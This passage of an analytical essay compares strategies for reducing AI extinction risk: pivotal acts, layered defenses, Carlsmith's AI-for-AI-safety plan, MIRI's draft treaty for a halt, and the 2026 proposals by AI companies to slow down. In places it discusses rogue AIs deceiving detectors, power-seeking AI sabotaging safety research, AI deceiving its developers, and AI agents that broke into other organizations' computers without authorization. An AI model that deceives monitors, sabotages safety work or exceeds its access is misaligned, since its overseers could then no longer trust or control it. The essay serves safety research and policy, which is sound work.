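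Two other commenters tried to fill in some of the details. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought Yudkowsky made hacking sound too easy. To use the Rowhammer attack, an attacker has to know the target's exact hardware and software, get the target to run their code, and keep that code running undisturbed for minutes or days. The commenter said researchers had reproduced the attack dozens of times in the eight years since its discovery, but nobody had used it in the wild. Engineers can already make some systems extremely hard to hack, for example by storing a fixed program in read-only memory and having three separate computers check each other. This design works for a satellite, but not for a laptop whose owner wants to install new programs.

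Detecting a rogue AI is much harder, because the detector has to read data that the AI may have written to deceive it. The other commenter saw four possibilities. An imprecise detector shuts down harmless computers if it is quick to act and misses rogue AIs if it is slow to act. A precise detector either never needs an update, which is hard to believe, or gets regular updates, which an AI could corrupt by hacking the people who write them.

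False alarms could be a serious problem even with a very good detector. Suppose it checks a million computer systems a year, one of which runs a rogue AI. If it wrongly flags only one harmless system in 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms for the one real case. The engineer suspected that a non-nuclear pulse device would need an explosive warhead, so acting on a false alarm would be like firing a missile, possibly at China or Russia. Human reviewers could catch many errors, but a rogue AI could spread while they worked.

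### Many layers or one decisive event

The immune system is only one possible process, so its flaws don't settle whether another could work. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and Rob Bensinger debated this more general issue in comments on Critch's essay and on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. Kulveit compared AI safety to the many layers of defense in a nuclear power plant. He accepted that heroic acts can work, and wrote that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the plant safely. But he claimed that most of a plant's safety comes from other kinds of measures.

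Kulveit thinks looking for pivotal acts replaces a messy problem with one that is tidier but harder to solve. He would rather look for "steering forces" that push many people in a safe direction, such as profit, culture or useful theory. He thinks these forces could become strong enough without any single event that people recognize as important at the time, though he doesn't claim that the commercial incentive to align AI will be enough by itself.

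Bensinger answered that rules about complex systems in general provide very little information about AGI. If AGI is an exception, he argued, people who rely on such a rule will get no warning and will die. He compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock. In his view, concrete plans look harder than vague ones mainly because their difficulties are visible.

Bensinger welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but had four reasons for not limiting the search to processes. He thought that something resembling an act would probably be necessary, and that humanity already had too few options to rule any out. He also worried that plans with many steps and actors make it harder to see which part is supposed to save the world, and so harder to spot flaws, and that design by committee would delay promising projects until it was too late. He expects AGI to destroy the world within a few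 years of its invention unless somebody completes a pivotal act or process first. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so he considers any unnecessary step extremely dangerous.

This led him to distinguish two meanings of "safer", because a policy can be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to be followed by one. His example was the ban that the FDA, the American drug regulator, placed on COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but he thought the lack of testing did far more harm. A slow process could likewise carry little risk itself but leave the world exposed to AGI built by others. The distinction is useful, but it applies to both routes, because a pivotal act can also have effects beyond the act itself, such as alarming competitors.

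Kulveit gave planned pivotal acts a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger, by contrast, gave processes the same chance of being what saves the future, if anything does.

Bensinger nevertheless wanted people to discuss both openly, and his main complaint was that Critch was making pivotal acts taboo. He argued that even someone who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that an act will be necessary should want humanity to be ready for that case. Suppose a taboo reduces the chance of survival in worlds where an act is necessary from 30 to 10 percent. This lowers the overall chance of survival by 2 percentage points, so the taboo is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival in the other 90 percent of worlds by more than about 2.2 points. It might do so if Critch is right about fear and racing. But most of the harm he describes comes from institutions that intend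 to carry out an act, and a taboo on discussion could make those intentions harder to discover.

In his 2022 essay *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit traced much of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will improve smoothly or in jumps. He compared jumps to a sheer cliff, and smooth but fast progress to a steep slope that looks like a cliff from a distance. Smooth progress, however fast, would produce intermediate systems. One might be slightly better than people in some fields but still bad at planning to kill everyone, while another might try to deceive its developers but do it clumsily. Developers could test their methods on such systems, slow down when they saw trouble, and probably get more than one try at alignment. If AI's abilities jump, methods that worked the day before may suddenly fail.

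One commenter objected that gradual improvement is no better than a sudden jump if it takes an AI from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that developers with good monitoring could still stop the training partway. The commenter doubted that even two years would help much, because hard safety problems take longer to solve and competition would prevent a pause. Another commenter thought the important question was whether AI improves faster than people can respond. Such rapid improvement is a bigger problem for a pivotal process than for a pivotal act, because more people have to respond.

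### What four modest measures could achieve

In an earlier example, ten small measures brought a hazard of 5 percent a year down to about 0.5 percent. A few stronger ones could do nearly as well. Suppose that four measures, such as better network security and tests before release, each stop 40 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If they work independently, each lets through 60 percent of what the others miss, so the remaining hazard is

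5% × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.65% a year

The risk over 50 years falls from 92 percent to 28 percent.

The result depends heavily on the layers of defense failing independently, and they often share a weakness. In 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, used American regulators' contested approval of the AP1000 reactor to argue that reactor safety assessments are fundamentally implausible. Layers can make a plant safer even if nobody can calculate exactly how safe, so this argument doesn't refute Kulveit. But it is a reason to distrust a figure like 0.65 percent, which people in a world with dangerous AGI couldn't check by counting catastrophes.

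In the worst case, all four measures stop the same 40 percent of catastrophes, so four are no better than one. Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose one dangerous AI in five is capable enough to get past every measure, and each measure stops half of the rest. Each still stops 40 percent overall, but together they leave a hazard of 1.25 percent a year, nearly twice what it would be if the measures failed independently.

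| | Remaining hazard | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 5% a year | 92% | 99% |
| Four independent measures | 0.65% a year | 28% | 48% |
| Four measures, one AI in five evades them all | 1.25% a year | 46% | 71% |
| Four measures that stop the same cases | 3% a year | 78% | 95% |

A shared weakness also limits how much further measures can reduce the risk. Ten independent measures of the same strength would bring the 50-year risk below 2 percent, but if one AI in five could evade all ten, the risk would still be 39 percent. A new measure aimed at the most capable systems would then reduce it far more than an eleventh of the same kind.

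Measures can also lapse together. If a war or a change of government suspended all four independent measures for 5 of the 50 years, the total risk would rise from 28 to 42 percent, because the five unprotected years would add almost as much hazard as the other 45.

Even if nothing lapses, a hazard of 0.65 percent a year brings the total risk to 50 percent after about 107 years, unless a lasting good outcome arrives first. Raemon similarly warned that many helpful-sounding plans might not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

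The parts of a process can start working before the whole is complete. The earlier comparison with a pivotal act left out this advantage because it treated the process as all or nothing. If the four independent measures arrive after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, the total risk over 50 years is 52 percent, compared with 70 percent if all four arrive together after 20 years.

### Can defense keep up with attack?

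Kulveit suggested aiming for a future in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. No AI can do so today, so people would have to keep it that way as AI improves. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* thought this might be impossible because so many defenses would have to be ready in time. People and their AI systems would need protection against nanobots, plagues, attacks on the power grid, ecological collapse, stolen military hardware, information warfare, and attempts to trick countries into nuclear war.

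The defenses on the commenter's list guard against different attacks, so they can all be necessary, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. Adding layers against the same attack, by contrast, reduces the risk because the attacker has to get through all of them. The commenter thought humanity would probably survive the failure of any one defense except the one against nanobots, but not the failure of two or three. If each of the seven defenses has an independent 90 percent chance of being ready, and disaster follows if the nanobot defense or any two of the others fail, the risk of disaster is about 20 percent. If each defense has only a 70 percent chance, the risk is about 71 percent.

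There are several reasons to expect defenders to be late. Many defenses require countries to cooperate and spend money on threats that still look hypothetical. A defensive AI also has to obey the law and wait for its operators' permission, whereas a rogue AI can steal money, hack into computers and manipulate people. The commenter added that defenders won't fully trust their own AI. For example, protecting nuclear weapons against a hostile AI might require giving another AI access to the computers that control them, and military officers would probably refuse.

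Defenders have advantages too. They can openly buy hardware, hire people and ask the authorities for help, while a rogue AI has to hide. They may also have more and better AI systems, at least if aligned systems arrive first. The balance probably differs between fields. Once a software flaw has a fix, millions of computers can install it within days, but stopping a new disease means producing medicines or protective equipment and getting them to people who may not want them. An average across fields would be misleading, because an attacker can choose the field where defenses are weakest.

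### Carlsmith's proposal to use AI for AI safety

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives the most developed recent plan for strengthening many defenses at once. He wants people to use as much AI labor as possible on the alignment problem. In a later essay in the same series, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he says that he works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

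Carlsmith wants AI to help with "safety progress", "risk evaluation" and "capability restraint". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. AI could do alignment research, which he considers its most important use and examines in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. It could also protect the wider world by repairing software, watching for rogue AIs or developing rapid tests for new diseases. Risk evaluation means measuring and forecasting how dangerous a system is, and AI could design tests and make forecasts that people can check against events. Capability restraint means holding back when the next step would be unsafe. AI might help rivals negotiate, or design ways to verify that both sides keep an agreement.

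Carlsmith thinks the search for pivotal acts can mislead people about how safety improves. It might improve through small contributions from a very large number of people and AI systems, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He credits the point to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and also cites Critch. Carlsmith's plan resembles a pivotal process in drawing on many contributors, although a single company could also start using its own AI to improve safety without waiting for anyone's agreement.

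The plan depends on a race between two feedback loops. More capable AI helps developers build even more capable AI, and safe AI helps them learn how to use the next generation safely. For example, safety research might be 3 years ahead of what developers have built, measured in years of work at today's pace. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety stays ahead. If it makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research only four times as fast, the lead shrinks by 6 years every year and disappears after six months.

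Carlsmith is especially interested in a possible "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. He thinks this may be the best time to pause if the world can manage only a short pause. In one example, a year's pause gives four years' worth of safety work in the sweet spot, but only one year's worth before AI can help. But he warns that people who race to the edge of disaster may be unable to stop there, and he says that practice with earlier pauses could make later ones easier.

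Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts implies that there may be no sweet spot, because any AI useful enough to save the world would also be able to destroy it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and lists two other basic objections: people may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good, and a power-seeking AI may deliberately do bad safety work while helping to make AI more capable. According to a statement from early 2024 that he quotes, MIRI's leaders thought people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment at all. Carlsmith thinks giving up on AI's help now would be a great mistake, though he allows that it might eventually prove necessary.

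Sabotage would be especially harmful because it could make the layers fail together. If one company's model did the alignment research, ran the safety tests and watched for rogue AIs, a single hidden flaw could ruin all three. Using models from several developers would help, unless similar training had given them the same flaw. Carlsmith also mentions in a footnote that better cybersecurity might make the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent.

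A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a problem closer to Critch's concerns. Carlsmith's simple model follows one developer, whose safety methods either keep up with its AI or don't, but humanity's survival depends on every developer. (Carlsmith replied that he had discussed multiple actors in an earlier essay.) Sharing safety research would help the developers who wanted to use it, but the others would have to be restrained somehow.

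Restraint can be useful without stopping progress completely. In the example with the two feedback loops, slowing capability research from ten times today's pace to five makes the safety lead last three years instead of six months. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long global pause, which is one reason he emphasizes AI labor so much. But he considers restraint extremely important, because if alignment turns out to be hard, researchers will need as much time as they can get.

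## An international halt in place of an aligned AGI

MIRI now puts what hope it has in the kind of long global pause that Carlsmith considers unlikely. It still wants to end the acute risk period, but instead of an aligned AGI, it wants governments to agree to stop the development of AI smarter than people. MIRI has therefore dropped one of the six premises in the argument for a pivotal act, that only action using AGI can end the hazard in time.

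### Why MIRI changed its strategy

Barnett and Scher (2025), both of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, date the change to mid-2023 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. MIRI announced it in early 2024, in a post by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon.

The post gives two main reasons. The first is that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The research program it started in 2017 had "largely failed" by 2020, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The second is that the public and policymakers were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, Senator Chuck Schumer began by asking participants for their probability of doomsday.

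Bourgon wrote that the difficulties of a treaty are so obvious that until recently MIRI had much more hope for a solution using aligned AI. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research in the medium to long term.

If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, Bourgon wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. This resembles the emergency power that Critch had proposed in 2022 and Yudkowsky had called a fairy tale.

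MIRI's leaders seem to think a pivotal act using AGI is out of reach, not wrong in principle. The 2024 post doesn't mention pivotal acts, and its reasons are practical. A footnote names Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the leaders who want people to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. Arbital lists such enhancement among its candidate pivotal acts, so the two men haven't given up on decisive changes.

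Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). According to a summary by the podcast Askwho Casts AI, he argues that lawless violence wouldn't help because shutting down one company or one country's data center doesn't change where the world is heading. This argument doesn't apply to a successful pivotal act, which would stop everybody.

Barnett and Scher come closer to rejecting pivotal acts. They consider a "US National Project", essentially a pivotal act by a state, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. They rate its risks of war, lasting tyranny and losing control of the AI as high. They rate a halt's risk of tyranny as medium and the other two risks as low. These ratings are only the judgments of two people who favor a halt, but they show that MIRI's governance researchers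 would oppose a national project even if it were politically possible.

### What the draft agreement would require

In November 2025, four members of MIRI's governance team published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much progress would produce one, they want development to stop earlier, before an AGI can automate AI research.

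The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would handle daily work. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit some of them as members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear materials.

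Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A US-Chinese pact without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The same problem limits what companies can achieve by slowing down voluntarily.

**Training.** The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and they could use only methods on an approved list. Larger runs would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 cap, and people could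 go on using them.

Under the draft, owners would have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Countries would have 120 days to declare and consolidate their clusters, although the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years, according to an appendix.

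Governments would ban or monitor research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organizations. This is more feasible than it sounds because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Other countries could offer whistleblowers asylum.

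Under the draft, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site. But every such inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The most important check on these two countries would be each other's spies and satellites, which the draft allows them to keep using.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them. If they still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, and then sabotage their projects, seize chips or launch military strikes. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the others could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

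### How fast a compute cap erodes

A cap on computation weakens as algorithms improve, as does the limit of four chips in Yudkowsky's example. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the cap could do what would have taken 243 (3^5) times as much computation at the start.

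The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose 95 percent confidence interval corresponds to gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous AI takes 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms, a thousand times the cap. The table shows how long it would take until improved algorithms reduce the compute needed to within the cap. Its first row assumes that limits on research work well but not perfectly.

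| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute under a fixed cap over five years | Time until a dangerous AI fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 38 years |
| 1.8 times | 19 times | 12 years |
| 3 times | 243 times | 6.3 years |
| 5.3 times | 4,200 times | 4.1 years |

The technical body could lower the cap, but this wouldn't work for long. To offset threefold gains, it would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. In just over four years the cap would fall to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to shrink, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

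The proposal would restrict research as well as computation. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the council would have to approve the change for it to last longer than thirty days. Tests on models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would help officials notice if algorithms were still improving.

Average rates can hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another approach to AI might need so much less computation than current methods that the cap would hardly restrain it.

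How long the halt can last thus depends mostly on the research limits, which are harder to verify than the limits on chips. A data center uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The draft also relies on existing models being fairly harmless, and it describes the models of August 2025 as not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If a halt begins after AI can do a large part of AI research, inspectors will have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as prevent new training. This is much harder, which is one reason MIRI wants a halt soon.

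### What would end the halt

The agreement has no end date, and MIRI's team thinks it might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- Alignment researchers have successfully solved problems for years and agree that their methods work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious, globally monitored project exists to build the technology.

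Governments could add further conditions, such as ones about unemployment or the concentration of power. The halt thus provides a respite and a plan for using it, and governments could extend the halt, as Bensinger wanted from a pivotal act.

The value of an international halt depends on how much hazard remains and whether that hazard grows. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent a year without a halt, and a halt lowers it to 0.5 percent. The remaining hazard comes from secret projects and countries outside the agreement. The table gives the total risk if this remaining hazard stays constant, grows slowly or quickly as algorithms improve, or stays constant until the agreement collapses and the hazard returns to 5 percent.

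| | Risk over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Halt, constant hazard | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Halt, hazard doubles every 20 years | 6% | 13% | 35% |
| Halt, hazard doubles every 4 years until it is back at 5% | 13% | 45% | 80% |
| Halt, constant hazard, 3% yearly chance of collapse | 10% | 25% | 53% |

With fast-improving algorithms, the hazard returns to 5 percent after about 13 years, so the halt mostly delays the risk. Even a small yearly chance that the halt collapses adds up to a large one over several decades. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of unlimited duration on medium-range nuclear missiles in 1987, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

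A collapse would be especially dangerous because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips and dismantle the factories, which might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI, whereas burning the GPUs would destroy them.

The long-run risk also depends on how likely the halt is to end well. If the annual chance during the halt is 0.5 percent for catastrophe and 2 percent for a good ending, the chance of eventual catastrophe is 20 percent. If the halt instead reduces both annual chances from 5 to 0.5 percent, the chance of eventual catastrophe stays at 50 percent, and only the average wait for an ending changes, from ten years to a hundred.

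Under the council's rules, either the United States or China can block a change to the agreement. This makes it harder to lift the halt too early, but one government could also keep it in place after researchers had solved alignment.

### Would governments join and comply?

Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. MIRI was still promoting a halt in June 2026, when it published a memo on promising signals about AI governance from China, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

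Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that governments would want to comply, because a government that regarded building superintelligence as suicide would have no reason to cheat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that even North Korea hasn't used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die.

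The page grants that a government might be reckless enough to proceed if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. This is a problem for the draft, which argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. A leader who believes the risk is 10 percent is much closer to that reckless government than to someone who expects certain death. Such a leader might sign the agreement and still be tempted to cheat, so compliance would depend on monitoring and threats.

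Both great powers would have to declare their clusters on the same timetable, which avoids the Baruch Plan's quarrel over who should disarm first. But the United States would give up its technological lead, as the draft admits, and an American government that thought it was winning would have less reason to sign.

Even if both signed, each might suspect the other of running a secret project. Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and electricity use. Finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The next table gives the draft's figures for how long clusters of various sizes need to reach the cap. It also extends them to the hypothetical dangerous run of 10^27 FLOP, ignoring limits on memory and networking.

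| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the cap | Time for the dangerous run today | After five years of threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3 years | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | 7 weeks |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | 16 months |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | 8 years |

With today's algorithms, small hidden clusters could break the rules but would be nearly useless for training a dangerous AI. After five years of uninterrupted research on algorithms, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be a serious threat. The research limits therefore preserve the cap and also keep any secret project large enough to find.

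Larger hidden clusters may be possible from the start. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If a government collected 100,000 of them in one place, spies would have about four months to notice before a training run finished. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that even at a declared site, inspectors would have difficulty telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

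### War and abuse

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing the halt could itself start a war. According to If Anyone Builds It, members may have to use military force against a country determined to press ahead, and saving the human race would justify even a war. Yudkowsky and Soares say every effort should go into making the threat clear, so that nobody miscalculates. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

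Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strike is a poor guide to what would happen if the target were China, Russia or the United States. The draft does have one advantage over deterrence by sabotage, because its thresholds would give rivals a published standard for what should trigger an attack. Critics of MAIM doubted that rivals could agree on such a standard.

To compare the risk of war with the hazard the halt removes, suppose enforcement adds a 0.5 percent yearly chance of nuclear war, and count such a war as equal to extinction, which overstates the harm. The total hazard under the halt is then 1 percent a year, compared with 5 percent without it. But if the hazard from AI were only 0.5 percent a year without the halt, the risk of war alone would cancel the benefit. People who doubt that AI is very dangerous therefore have good reason to oppose this kind of enforcement, even if they would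 support inspections and sanctions.

Governments could also abuse the monitoring. They would gain powers to inspect data centers, follow researchers' careers and punish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because a private company could build an aligned superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

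Their answer is convincing if superintelligence is close. If it is far away, citizens would bear the burden of the monitoring for decades to prevent something that wouldn't have happened in that time. One especially questionable clause in the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then don't have to prove intent, but a hostile government could use the clause as a pretext to attack a rival's commercial project.

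### Force without consent

Members of the coalition could bomb data centers in a country that never signed the agreement. The halt is therefore still open to one of the main objections to pivotal acts, which is that they use force against people who haven't consented to them.

The draft justifies such attacks as self-defense, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. A laboratory planning a pivotal act could give the same justification. The draft also calls these attacks "pre-emptive", but strategists would call many of them preventive, because a data center that might produce a dangerous AI in a year isn't an imminent threat.

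Members of an international halt consent to its rules in advance and promise not to retaliate against measured enforcement. They also give up the technology they deny to others, whereas a group that carries out a pivotal act keeps its AGI. This should make outsiders less afraid that the enforcers want to rule them. But members are not fully equal, since the United States and China have vetoes that the others lack.

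Publicity makes a larger difference for countries that refuse to join. They would know the limits beforehand and could avoid an attack by respecting them. An attacking state would have to announce its target and its conditions for stopping, and the draft forbids annexation and regime change. Countries could not avoid a secret plan to destroy everyone's chips by following known limits. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls the libertarian argument that all government rests on violence, but he now sees an important distinction between two "shapes of violence". Whether people can avoid the violence by obeying a known rule is surely a large part of any such distinction.

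The draft allows a single member to attack before anyone else has approved, so having many parties is less of a safeguard than it first appears. If 20 members are able to strike, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a strike is necessary, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 18 percent a year. If two particular governments both had to agree, the chance would be 0.01 percent.

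Requiring joint approval, though, makes it harder to act on a real threat in time. If each of the two governments independently has an 80 percent chance of recognizing the threat in time, both will do so only 64 percent of the time. The draft favors speed and leaves the review until after the attack. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

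A stricter version could require several governments to approve an attack, except when a dangerous training run is already in progress. Without this rule, a great power could attack alone and then protect itself from judgment. Its attack would resemble a pivotal act in most respects, but the target would have had a public warning and a chance to comply.

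## The 2026 proposals by leading AI companies to slow down together

MIRI wants governments to stop the leading AI companies. In 2026 many people inside those companies asked for something milder. They wanted all the leading developers to slow down together, so that none would fall behind by being careful, rather than have one use its lead to disarm the others.

The first appeal came on 28 July, when 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that these companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling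 the pace of progress, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They didn't all expect the same thing from the tools. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred planning ahead to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, thought the letter helped create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

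*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. OpenAI did not say when, or even whether, a slowdown would be necessary. In its statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

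Schulman's point matters because some companies may be willing to slow down only if their rivals do. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, on the condition that the other leading laboratories took part and could credibly show they had slowed. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical, but conditional pledges can easily fail to take effect. If a company will slow down only when four rivals do, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the pledge has only a 41 percent chance of taking effect.

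### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and wrote that developers must slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organizations' computers, which neither company had intended. He proposed three steps:

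1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its systems and staff, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavorable. Infobae points out that letting outsiders check what Anthropic does isn't the same as slowing down. The second step would need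 an exemption from American antitrust law, because competitors normally can't agree to limit what they produce.

According to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*, Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, which was the plan's first step. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither man had endorsed the full plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, but the limits on speed remained unsettled.

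*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published on 30 November, came close to directly addressing the argument for a pivotal act. Amodei denied that Anthropic's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants the company to show that careful practices are possible and make competitors copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

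The strategy still depends on staying near the front. Amodei says a leading company can influence others more, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and drawing its competitors into both.

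### What an extra year or two is worth

Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time to advance alignment. Nearly all of the reduction in hazard depends on whether they do so.

Suppose dangerous AI arrives in one year and creates a hazard of 5 percent a year from then on. If a slowdown postpones its arrival by two years but leaves the hazard unchanged, the risk over 50 years falls only from 91 to 90 percent. If researchers use the two years to develop methods that lower the hazard to 0.5 percent a year, the risk falls to 21 percent.

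| | Risk over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 36% | 91% | 99% |
| Two-year slowdown, nothing achieved | 30% | 90% | 99% |
| Two-year slowdown, later hazard 0.5% a year | 3% | 21% | 38% |
| No slowdown, same methods arrive two years after dangerous AI | 13% | 28% | 44% |

The last row accounts for the alignment work researchers would do without a slowdown. If they would find the same methods by the same date anyway, the slowdown lowers the 50-year risk only from 28 to 21 percent, because the world avoids two years of high hazard. The slowdown reduces the risk much more if researchers would never find the methods during a race, perhaps because each new generation of AI would make their latest results obsolete.

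Amodei argues that the time gained by slowing down would be productive now, although he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. His argument resembles Carlsmith's idea of a sweet spot and has the same weakness, which is that nobody knows how long the necessary research will take.

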